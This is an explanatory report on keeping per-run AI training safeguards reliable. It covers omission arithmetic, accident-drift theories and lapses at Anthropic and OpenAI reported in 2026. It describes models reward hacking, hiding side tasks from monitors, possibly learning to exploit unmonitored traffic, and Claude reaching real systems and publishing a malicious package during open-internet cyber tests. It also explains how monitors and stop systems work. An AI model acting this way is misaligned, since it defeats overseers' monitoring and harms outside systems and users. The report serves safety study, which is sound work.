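# Keeping per-run safety procedures reliable across thousands of routine training experiments

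## What per-run safeguards are and why repetition makes them hard to keep

A per-run safeguard is a safety step that a company has to apply to every training run the step covers. A training run is one execution of a job that changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Training runs range from the months-long job behind a released model to an afternoon's experiment with a new scoring rule, and AI companies run thousands of them. A typical per-run safeguard is cutting a run off from the internet, which is simple to describe but doesn't protect a run if somebody forgets to do it.

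Per-run safeguards are hard to keep because there are so many runs. A team that gets a step right 999 times in 1,000 will still get it wrong several times over several thousand runs, and nobody will notice most of those mistakes.

### How a training run comes together

In pretraining, the first stage of training a large language model, the training program feeds the model an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights so that it predicts each next word better. Later stages rely on reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the program rewards the attempts that go well. An RL environment combines a scoring rule with a task, such as fixing a bug so that certain tests pass or finding a figure in a set of documents. A grader, which may be a short script or another language model, scores each attempt, and the score determines the reward. Current models usually write out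 their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act.

During an RL run, the model repeatedly writes and executes code, calls tools and looks things up, mostly with no person watching. OpenAI cites the volume of this unwatched activity as one reason for strict controls on its research, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

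To launch a run, a researcher typically writes a configuration file that specifies the starting weights, the datasets, the mix of RL environments with their graders, the number of chips, and how often to save a copy of the model. The researcher submits the file to a compute cluster, a large pool of machines that many jobs share. *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes OpenAI's cluster, where Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system, assigns jobs to machines. Role-based permissions limit what each person or program may access, and admission policies screen requests before the cluster accepts them.

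Engineers call the saved copies checkpoints. A team can use one to resume after a hardware fault, test a half-trained model, or undo recent training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it discarded three days of RL on a model named Mythos Preview in February 2026. It had seen signs that the model was gaming its rewards, so it resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the behavior began.

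No single person assembles all this. Anthropic mentions environment owners, environment quality and monitoring teams, an RL team and an alignment training team, and by spring 2026 the company was producing RL environments faster than its systems could vet them. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought), Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, guessed at the cause of one lapse. It suggested that many groups built environments in parallel, that each could make the same mistake independently, and that nobody was responsible for all of them, but acknowledged that it was speculating about another organisation. Anthropic blames several misconfigurations in its production code, which had grown messy over time. These explanations could both be true, and in either case the safety of a run depends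 on parts that the person launching it did not write.

### Five safeguards

Researchers read a model's chain of thought partly to find out whether the model intends to cheat. If the grader also sees the chain of thought, the score may come to depend on it, and training will then favour reasoning that looks good to the grader. Anthropic worries that this teaches a model to hide its actual reasoning. The safeguard is mundane code that strips the chain of thought from the transcript in every environment before the grader runs. Redwood Research suggests testing for leaks by altering the chain of thought, leaving the rest of the attempt unchanged, and checking whether the reward changes. Even if the grader never sees the chain of thought, the reasoning may not be candid. Redwood staff point out in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that rewarding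 a model's outputs can also shape its chain of thought, and that a model may inherit the problem from an earlier model whose text it trained on.

Blocking internet access keeps a model's mistakes or misbehaviour inside the company. OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that models in development may not have completed their safety training. A model trying to raise its score can also treat somebody else's server as part of the task. Both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed such cases from their testing in 2026. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI's most advanced models now train with a stored copy of the web. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI runs the training job in a sandbox (an isolated environment with few permissions), inside a virtual machine that separates the job from the underlying computer,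 behind a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

Developers filter hazardous data before the run starts. They decide what the model should never learn, such as working instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible, and a classifier removes matching documents. They hope that missing knowledge is harder for a misuser to extract than knowledge the model has but refuses to share. They have to filter every new data source, and a run that uses the unfiltered copy of a dataset looks normal from outside. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) studies a related approach that confines dual-use knowledge, which can serve both research and harm, to modules the developer can switch off.

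Companies also test for dangerous capabilities at checkpoints, such as whether a half-trained model can already carry out a serious cyberattack. Testing only at the end of training can be too late. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. One finding can change what every later run requires. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, as it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Mid-training tests can also cover behaviour. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed during training for alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend).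 The problems it found included increased susceptibility to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules.

A monitor is software that watches a run for signs of trouble, and it is of little use unless a named person has to respond to its alarms. In the system OpenAI describes, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which are slower and use more compute. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company requires this monitoring for all RL training with tools on models at least as capable as one it calls Sol, and puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the compute used to generate the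 monitored output. That overhead gives a researcher with a small experiment an obvious reason to ask whether it needs a monitor.

Developers have to decide which runs each safeguard covers. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest and did not apply it to every training run with tools. A run outside a safeguard's written scope goes unprotected by it even when everyone follows the rules.

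### Decisions that come once per model

Release decisions are different from per-run safeguards. At OpenAI, a group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a process for models that fall under the EU's AI Act.

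Such decisions are few, and the release waits until senior people have made them. A routine run, by contrast, goes ahead unless something stops it.

Some procedures fall in between. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier RL run. 卜 describes the steps in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety argument, the training team responds, and then several senior reviewers, including the chief scientist, each have a veto. This is formally a per-run requirement, but only a small number of runs could get so much attention, and those will not include experiments that take an afternoon.

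The release decision still depends on the routine work because reviewers use evidence from training. If graders have been shaping the chain of thought for months, a chain of thought that shows no sign of problems is weaker evidence than the reviewers suppose.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Let p be the omission rate, the share of runs on which somebody skips a required step or does it wrongly, and let N be the number of runs. The expected number of omissions is Np. A single run has no omission with probability 1 − p, so if the runs are independent, all N have none with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one omission is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

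Here is how that works out for 5,000 runs, an illustrative number:

| Omission rate p | Expected omissions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 39.3% |
| 0.001% | 0.05 | 4.9% |

Even if a team omits a safeguard in only 0.1% of runs, at least one omission becomes more likely than not by the 693rd run and is close to certain over 5,000 runs. Keeping the chance of any omission over those 5,000 runs to about 5% requires an omission rate of one in 100,000. With five safeguards, each omitted in 0.1% of runs, the expected number of omissions over 5,000 runs is 25.

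The formula for the probability of at least one omission assumes that omissions are independent, but one fault in shared code can disable a safeguard on many runs at once (a common-cause failure). The expected number of omissions, Np, is correct even without independence. For the same average rate, clustered omissions make a year with no omissions more likely and a bad year much worse.

### When one omission is enough

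Omitting a safeguard on internet access in five runs out of 5,000 can matter, because a model can do damage in a single run and the other 4,995 runs don't undo it. For this safeguard, the important figure is the chance of at least one omission across all the runs.

The effect of exposing the chain of thought to grading grows with the amount of exposure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* uses a linear rule of thumb. If the chain of thought contributes a spread in rewards one ten-thousandth as large as the total spread, training on N attempts changes the chain of thought about as much as training on N/10,000 attempts in which it accounts for the whole reward. The reviewers concede that frontier RL teams probably know much more about whether this holds. Even a tiny share of an enormous run can be a lot of training. Their conservative estimate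 for one OpenAI model assumes ten trillion tokens of RL, of which at most 0.015% were affected, which comes to 1.5 billion tokens. The average share may also be misleading, because Redwood Research suspects that exposure near the end of training has an outsized influence.

A missing monitor does harm only if something also goes wrong on that run. If serious incidents occur on a fraction q of runs, independently of where the monitor is missing, the expected number of unmonitored incidents is Npq. With q at 1% and the earlier figures, this is 0.05, which seems tolerable. But the independence assumption fails once a model can tell where monitoring is missing. Redwood Research warns that more capable models might learn that a small share of traffic is unmonitored and exploit it. The risk would then depend far more on the weakest point in monitoring than on average coverage.

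Skipping a capability test usually only delays the results, since the test can be run on the next checkpoint, unless the skipped test was the last before employees or customers got the model. The harm from a lapse in data filtering depends on the size of the lapse. A few unfiltered documents among billions probably teach a model little, but one run on a wholly unfiltered dataset could defeat the purpose of filtering, especially if later models train on that model's output.

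### Checklists, automated checks and enforcement by infrastructure

A checklist is a written list of steps that a person confirms. The term also covers forms and sign-offs. Before launching a run, a researcher might confirm that the graders receive no chain of thought, that the network is closed, and that a specific person will respond to monitor alerts overnight.

An automated check is software that tests whether a safeguard is in place and reports the result. A person or another system then handles the response. Anthropic built an automated review that examined all its RL environments before and during training runs. When the review flagged an environment, a human had to decide what to do.

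Enforcement by infrastructure means building the safeguard into shared systems, so that a run without it cannot start or continue. OpenAI's *Control Room*, introduced in November 2026, connects to every research workload in which a model generates output. Once staff or a monitor orders a job to stop, the system rejects that job's next request for model output, according to *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. All output from the job ends within 35 seconds, whatever the researcher's code does. For frontier models the system also fails closed, so if Control Room breaks down, the models stop producing output until it is back.

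## Theories of why routine procedures erode

Calculations of how omissions add up over many runs assume a fixed omission rate. Researchers who study accidents in spaceflight, military aviation, shipping and hospitals argue that the rate tends to rise once a procedure becomes routine, even among conscientious people. Their accounts differ on who changes the practice and whether anyone notices. Engineers who do human reliability analysis instead estimate how often a person misses a step on any one occasion and how much a second person's check helps.

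### Normalization of deviance

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. After ten years of research, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, rejected the account that NASA managers under schedule and budget pressure had knowingly overridden engineers' objections. The press and the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the US government, had settled on that account.

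She described a cycle that NASA went through repeatedly. A flight returned with a sign of danger, such as a damaged O-ring. Engineers and managers formally acknowledged the problem, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. But each review compared the new damage with what the previous review had accepted. The standard for the O-ring joint went from conservative in 1977 to very risky by 1986 without anyone deciding on a change that large.

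Successful flights made this worse. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers added heat-resistant putty as another sealant, and because the shuttle kept coming back, the fixes seemed to work. Engineers warned about the cold before Challenger's last launch, but they lacked the data to persuade managers that it was unsafe to fly.

NASA's standard shifted even though it held its reviews, and an AI company could lose a safeguard in the same way while completing all its paperwork. Suppose a team gets a waiver (a recorded, approved exception) to run one small experiment with internet access. The next team asks for a longer run and cites the first waiver, and a third team cites the second. If reviewers compare each request only with the last one they approved, they may approve a run that they would have refused at the start.

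### Practical drift

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Investigators spent almost two years on the case and found no culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook attributed the accident to practical drift, which he described as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

The process starts when planners write rules for a whole operation with the occasions in mind when several units must coordinate closely. On most days the units barely need each other, so the rules look like a burden, and each unit adjusts them to its own work. The adjustments succeed, and newcomers learn them as the normal way to do the job. According to Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift*, the danger is that nobody reports the adjustments to the centre. Every unit keeps assuming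 that the others follow the written rules, until they have to work together and their practices don't fit. In northern Iraq, the helicopters customarily stayed on one radio frequency inside the no-fly zone while the fighters used another, so the helicopter crews could not hear the fighter pilots' calls.

Practical drift requires several groups and a long period without incidents, and an AI company can easily have both. It does not require pressure from management or a bad decision. For example, the people who write a grader may assume that the environment builders strip out the chain of thought, while the environment builders assume that the grader ignores it.

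### Migration towards the boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Jens Rasmussen (1997) tried to describe the forces that move everyday work towards unsafe practice. He pictured work as movement inside a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Inside this space people have considerable freedom and constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. Management pushes these variations towards efficiency, and people's own preferences push them towards less effort. Both pressures move practice towards the safety boundary, even though nobody wants an accident.

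Redundant defences make this migration hard to notice. Designers of hazardous plants install several defences so that one can fail without causing harm. A worker who breaches one therefore sees no effect, and the danger depends on whether people elsewhere have breached the others. Rasmussen concluded that such defences are likely to degrade systematically when cost pressure dominates. One of his cases is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. He traced the disaster to choices about passenger numbers, lorry loads, berths, schedules and crew working patterns. People in separate departments made these choices, each trying to save money, and could not see how their choices combined.

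A machine learning team could get into the same position if one engineer leaves a monitor off a run because the network is closed, and another opens the network for a download because they assume the monitor is on.

Rasmussen was sceptical of the usual remedies. People tend to use up an added safety margin, as drivers may do with anti-lock brakes, and a safety campaign works only while it continues to counter the pressure of the work. He thought it more promising to make the boundary of safe operation visible to the people working near it and let them learn to handle it.

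### Violations that everyone tolerates

René Amalberti and colleagues adapted Rasmussen's model to health care in 2006. They began from the paradox that heavily protected systems give people more rules to violate. In extremely safe systems, violations may outnumber errors.

Amalberti and colleagues describe three phases. Designers first set a safe range of practice. Staff then start to deviate from it, because managers want more output and because the deviations make work easier. The deviations mostly do no harm, and managers who benefit from them ignore them. The system is now in what the researchers call "borderline tolerated conditions of use", and it can stay there for a long time or return to the written standard. In the last phase, some deviations become extreme and reach the "forbidden space", where patients face direct danger. English and Vincent (2026), in *Is it safe to conduct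 interventional research?*, write that staff may know at first that a workaround adds risk but come to accept it if they see no obvious harm, or if the hospital cannot measure it.

The remedies depend on how far practice has drifted from the procedure. Amalberti and colleagues recommended relaxing some constraints, strengthening peer control, and restraining the few people whose violations are dangerous. They did not think violations could be eliminated altogether.

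English and Vincent object to the word "forbidden" because health workers in hospitals with too few staff and too little equipment often have no safe option, and the health system tolerates the resulting risk whether or not anyone admits it. Their examples from newborn units range from checking stable babies less often under agreed criteria, to missing scheduled measurements on severely ill babies, to giving treatment without confirming the patient's identity. Blaming the nurse is pointless if the ward has a fraction of the nurses it needs. The objection also applies to AI companies. When Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than its systems could vet them, engineers could not have closed the gap just by being more conscientious.

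### The feedback these accounts share

All four accounts depend on lopsided feedback. Whoever skips a step saves time immediately, while any harm comes rarely, later, and often to somebody else. If omitting a safeguard causes visible harm once in 2,000 times, a team that omits it 100 times has a 95% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. But 100 uneventful omissions are weak evidence of safety, because even if the harm rate were 3%, about one team in twenty would see no harm. At a 3% rate, 5,000 unprotected runs would include about 150 harmful ones.

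The feedback for some per-run safeguards is probably worse than this. A run that wrongly lacks internet access crashes when it tries to download something, and the researcher fixes the setting within the hour, but a run that wrongly has access works normally. Researchers will therefore correct the mistakes that make runs too restricted and leave in place the ones that make them too permissive. Letting a grader see the chain of thought by mistake is even harder to notice, because training proceeds normally and the reasoning may look better than before.

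Teams also have an incentive to skip monitoring, because running without a monitor immediately frees the compute it would have used. This is an unusually measurable case of Rasmussen's push towards efficiency. The analogy with hospitals and ferries is weaker in one respect, because a nurse has to repeat a check by hand for every patient, whereas a training team can write a safeguard into shared code once. Tiredness and boredom then matter less, and the more likely problem is that the code's coverage erodes as people add new environments and exceptions.

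### Two views of rules

If skilled people keep departing from a rule, either the people or the rule may be at fault. Hale and Borys reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules in *Working to rule, or working safely?* (2013) and found two opposed ways of thinking about such rules.

On the top-down view, experts set rules in advance as fixed and comprehensive limits on what workers may do, and managers should suppress violations. One good argument for this view, from Rasmussen's own analysis, is that the person doing the work can't see whether the other defences are intact, so even an excellent engineer lacks the facts to judge whether a step is unnecessary. A firm rule also protects people under pressure, because a junior researcher with a deadline can cite it as a reason to stop without having to win an argument.

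The bottom-up view treats rules as local and changeable, and the people doing the work as the experts. The companion paper on managing rules, also called *Working to rule or working safely?*, describes competence on this view as largely the ability to adapt rules to the situation. Defenders of the view can point out that rule writers never foresee everything. Rasmussen observed that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can strike by following them exactly.

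Violations can be almost unavoidable when a rule conflicts with the work it governs. Catino (2026), in *Inevitable violations?*, draws on research from the 1990s to describe British Rail's shunters, who coupled wagons together. The rules prohibited shunters from standing between wagons while either was moving, to keep them from being crushed. But many couplings were too short to connect once the buffers were fully extended, and the best way to join them was to stand between the wagons as they eased together. Shunters did this routinely, and accidents happened when one of them slipped or lost concentration. Catino argues that punishment alone won't fix such a situation. Management has to bring the rule and the work closer together, and the workers have to agree with the rule.

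Which view is more suitable depends on the per-run safeguard. A fixed limit makes sense for internet access, because there is usually one right setting and the researcher launching a run is badly placed to judge the risk of an exception. Stripping the chain of thought takes more judgement, because a new environment may store the model's reasoning in a format that the existing code does not recognise, and somebody then has to adapt the procedure. Snook's account suggests that whoever adapts it must tell the people who own it.

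### Putting numbers on omission

None of these accounts gives an error rate, which engineers need to calculate the risk of nuclear accidents. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out to provide one in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), an analyst breaks a job into steps and draws a tree that branches into success or failure at each one. The analyst then assigns an error probability to each branch, adjusts it for conditions such as stress and skill, and multiplies along the branches to get the probability of each outcome.

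The final edition, *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, followed in 1983. It estimates the chance of missing any one item in a written procedure as follows:

| How the person uses the procedure | Ten items or fewer | More than ten items |
|---|---|---|
| Ticks off each item, correctly | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Has no check-off spaces, or misuses them | 0.3% | 1% |

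If the person should use the written procedure but doesn't, the estimate is 5%. By these estimates, ticking items off reduces omissions by a factor of about three, but whether people use the procedure at all matters more.

These rates apply to each item, so the chance of missing something grows with the length of the list. Someone who uses a 20-item checklist as intended before each run, ticking off items as they go, would still miss at least one item in about 6% of runs, assuming that omissions are independent. Over 5,000 runs, the expected total is 300 missed items.

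### Why a second checker helps less than expected

A colleague's check adds less protection if both people tend to miss the same problems. If each person independently misses a given problem 1% of the time, both miss it once in 10,000 times. But a checker who knows that a careful colleague has already looked may read less carefully, and two people who learned the job from the same instructions may share a blind spot. Swain and Guttmann call this dependence, and THERP divides it into five levels. The formulas give the probability that the checker fails when the first person has already failed, where N is the checker's error probability when working independently. The last column assumes that the first person also errs 1% of the time.

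| Dependence | Checker's error probability | With N = 1% | Expected double failures in 5,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 0.5 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | about 6% | 3 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | about 15% | 8 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | about 50% | 25 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 50 |

Each formula raises the checker's probability of failure from N toward 1, by a twentieth of the gap for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and half for high. Even if N were zero, the checker would still fail 5% of the time under low dependence and 50% under high dependence, so making the check more independent helps far more than picking a better checker. A reviewer who tests whether a run can reach the internet is more independent than one who reads the same configuration file as the author, with the author's explanation beside it.

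### How far to trust the estimates

The data behind these figures are weak. Swain and Guttmann drew on nuclear plants and simulators, other industries, military work, experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. They presented the probabilities as good enough for comparing equipment and procedures within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". They give the check-off figures an uncertainty factor of three, so an estimate of 0.3% is compatible with anything from 0.1% to about 1%.

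The dependence formulas have even less evidence behind them. Yang and Park point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the original developers assigned the fractions without empirical support. An analyst also has to judge which level of dependence applies, and in the example above, choosing high instead of low changes the answer eightfold.

The handbook's estimates are for people operating valves, switches and displays in nuclear plants, so the 0.3% omission rate can't be applied to launching a training run. Its comparisons probably do carry over: people skip more items on longer lists, ignoring a list is worse than using it imperfectly, and two checks together catch fewer errors than their separate error rates suggest.

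### Predictions and the charge of hindsight

A fixed THERP estimate implies that the omission rate should stay roughly level while working conditions stay the same, but the four accounts of erosion imply that it should rise after a rule takes effect. A company that logs omissions could check which prediction holds by plotting the rate each month. In the handbook, Swain and Guttmann do allow for some decline through repetition. They estimated that an inspector on a daily round becomes less likely each day to notice the same thing out of place.

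The accounts of erosion also make predictions that differ from each other:

- If Vaughan is right, the paper trail should show formal approvals that grow more permissive, each justified by the one before. A reader who compares the latest waiver with the original limit would find a gap that no single decision explains.
- Snook's account implies that practice differs most between groups that rarely work together, and that each group wrongly believes the others follow the written rule. Separate interviews could test this.
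- On Rasmussen's model, people should omit slow and expensive steps more than quick ones, and omit them more when deadlines are close. The benefit of a safety campaign should fade after it ends.
- Amalberti and colleagues would expect erosion to begin soon after a rule arrives, once the managers who introduced it ask for more output. It should spread between colleagues and may then level off at whatever the managers tolerate.

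Critics can object that these accounts explain accidents only after they happen. Vaughan and Snook each started from a disaster and worked backwards, and Catino acknowledges that he reconstructs his cases in retrospect. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, a 2024 paper on patient safety, reports that early warning signs seem to come to light after every major accident. But investigators might find similar signs in any organisation they examined as closely. Catino cites a finding that rule breaches contribute to 70% of accidents in some industries, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many days without an accident also included a breach. Rasmussen pointed out that because everybody departs from the rules, investigators can always find someone who did.

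His own model is open to the same criticism if nobody can locate the safety boundary until somebody crosses it. An organisation that has had no accident could then count as either safe or still drifting, and no observation would show which. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, quoted in Westgard QC's *Normalization of Deviance*, describes the process as repeating "until something goes wrong", which reveals the gap between believed and actual risk. One accident can also fit more than one theory. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, explain the 1994 shootdown through inadequate control over safety at each level of the organisation.

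Vaughan answers part of this well by using the documentary record of the Challenger launch decisions to show why choices that look reckless now seemed reasonable to the people making them. She set out to correct the story of villainous managers, which hindsight had produced. Her method still can't show how many organisations accepted small deviations for years without harm.

Anyone can test whether practice drifts from the written procedure by choosing a rule in advance and counting omissions from its first day, as researchers have done in hospitals. It is much harder to test whether a given amount of drift makes a disaster likely, because disasters are rare and the organisations that have them differ in many other ways. An AI company has a reason to act on evidence of drift even if its link to disasters stays unsettled, since a run with an open network is unprotected whether or not anything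 goes wrong.

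## Failures that AI companies have reported

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several lapses in safeguards that they meant to apply every time. In some cases graders could read reasoning that staff believed they had removed, and in others a model could reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. Most of the detail comes from the companies themselves, although outside reviewers have examined parts of it.

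### Anthropic's three exposures of the chain of thought

Anthropic's rule is not to train on the chain of thought, and in December 2025 it added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued this practice (Anthropic, 2025). But the rule had not always been clear inside the company. Redwood Research lists three incidents in which Anthropic exposed a model's chain of thought to the process that judged it. It attributes the earliest, with Claude Opus 4, to unclear priorities about whether to avoid such exposure at all. A checklist or automated check would not have helped in that case, because nobody had a definite rule to check against.

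By the time it trained Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was trying to keep its graders from seeing the model's reasoning, but a technical error exposed the reasoning in some episodes. An episode is one attempt at a task during RL. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model in February, reports that the error affected less than 0.01% of training episodes. These fell disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. The small share is somewhat less reassuring for that reason, because safety researchers would especially want reasoning about misuse to be unshaped by grading.

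In an April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error. Code that calculated rewards had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's RL episodes. In some cases that code included preference models, which score answers by how much people would probably like them. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gave the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview.

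When Anthropic published the figure of less than 0.01% for Opus 4.6 in February, it had found one leak but not the larger error, which had already affected that model's training. The February report does not mention the larger error, and Anthropic has not said when it entered the code or when somebody noticed it. The error lasted through the training of three models.

Nobody knows how much harm it did to let graders see the models' reasoning. Anthropic thinks the exposure may have affected Mythos Preview's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down. In a test reported in the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic instructed its models to carry out a harmful side task alongside an ordinary one without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, but Opus 4.6 did so only 26% of the time. In February, Anthropic suggested that the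 two models' unreliable reporting of side tasks might come from training on text by earlier models, or from their habit of sometimes thinking aloud in their answers. It did not mention the larger grading error. The drop doesn't show that the exposure made Opus 4.6 more secretive, since the two models differ in many ways, but Anthropic could have ruled that explanation out if it had kept the reasoning from its graders.

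One author at Redwood Research doubts that the accidents were the main cause. He guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, and that most of the pressure comes from ordinary training on outputs, because the models don't sharply separate thinking from answering. If he is right, much of the problem would have remained even if the safeguard had always been followed.

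### The rollback and the April freeze

Anthropic caught a different problem much faster. In February 2026, it discarded three days of RL on Mythos Preview because the model was reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the task properly). According to Anthropic, the model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It had apparently learned this in environments whose instructions did mention one. It also repeatedly earned a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic changed the environments before it resumed training.

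The review of environments before training failed here, and Anthropic concedes that it did not catch every bad environment in time. Earlier, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had developed a tendency to reward hack that nobody detected until late in its training. By early 2026 the company had better tools for watching a run, and the odd notes were available for anyone to read. The rollback lost three days of work on one model.

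Overstretched vetting and misconfigurations in shared code built up over time and led to the April freeze, when Anthropic stopped all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month and overhauled the code. Environment owners used the time to test and repair their environments, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could enter another training run.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults including reward hacking, misconfiguration and broken tasks. Because the figure combines different kinds of fault, it doesn't show how often any one safeguard was omitted, and Anthropic did not publish how many of the flagged environments exposed the chain of thought. The figure probably understates the problem, because Anthropic admits that its detectors miss some flawed environments and that reviewers have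 wrongly dismissed some warnings.

Even so, a 10% fault rate is high for environments that many runs share. If one environment in ten is faulty and a run draws on 20 of them at random, the chance that it includes at least one faulty one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A researcher could follow every step of a launch procedure and still train on bad tasks in most runs.

### OpenAI's graders

OpenAI made a mistake much like Anthropic's. In part of the RL for several recent models, it gave language-model graders access to the chain of thought of the model in training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI discovered this when it built an automatic detector for such grading and ran it over past training runs. It had already released affected models when it published the finding.

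OpenAI sent a draft to Redwood Research before publication, and Redwood's staff responded with *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had two main reasons for thinking the damage was slight. Graders that could see the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that couldn't. The models' monitorability score, a measure of how much a monitor can learn from the chain of thought, also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

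The reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that the tests removed about 80% of the extra worry about deploying the models that the exposure would otherwise have caused. The remaining 20% comes from effects too small or too specific for the tests to detect. OpenAI had compared graders that saw the reasoning with blind graders that didn't, and they agreed about as often as two blind graders with slightly different instructions. Two blind graders might disagree 3% of the time, so this comparison could miss a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning.

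Even a small effect could matter if it suppressed evidence of a dangerous motive. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks it down only then. Since 1.5% of attempts were affected, this would happen in 1.5 of every 100,000 attempts overall. (The reviewer mistakenly gives 1.5 in 10,000.) Over a large enough run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the desire without losing it, with no change in the monitorability score. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer put the chance that the exposure had suppressed this kind of evidence at perhaps 3%.

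OpenAI also deliberately rewarded certain features of the reasoning, such as sounding confident, in experiments with various amounts of RL, and the features changed little. All but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any released model had. The reviewer found this persuasive for the features OpenAI tested, but rare admissions of bad intentions might respond to training at a different rate.

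The reviewer considers OpenAI's case very reasonable for readers who trust the company enough to assume that any missing facts favour it, but "absolutely not convincing" for those who suspect selective reporting. The most important missing fact is how much RL was involved, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI did revise its post to answer the reviewer's most important questions, which improved the public record.

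### Tests left open to the internet

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its cybersecurity tests had been running with an open internet connection. The models ran without their usual restrictions on hacking because the tests measured what they could do. These tests were evaluations and did not change any model's weights, but they relied on isolation from the internet, a safeguard that training runs also need. Companies repeat such tests thousands of times.

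In each test, Claude had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target in an environment built by an outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. Anthropic has identified four incidents, covering seven runs of 10 to 34 hours each, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

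Anthropic started looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one of its own. It used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and on July 30 it reported three incidents. But the agent had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR's planned independent investigation. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work, had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

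All four incidents came from one partner's environments, so this was a common-cause failure. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A separate check of its recent internal tests found various other misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to harm outside the sandbox.

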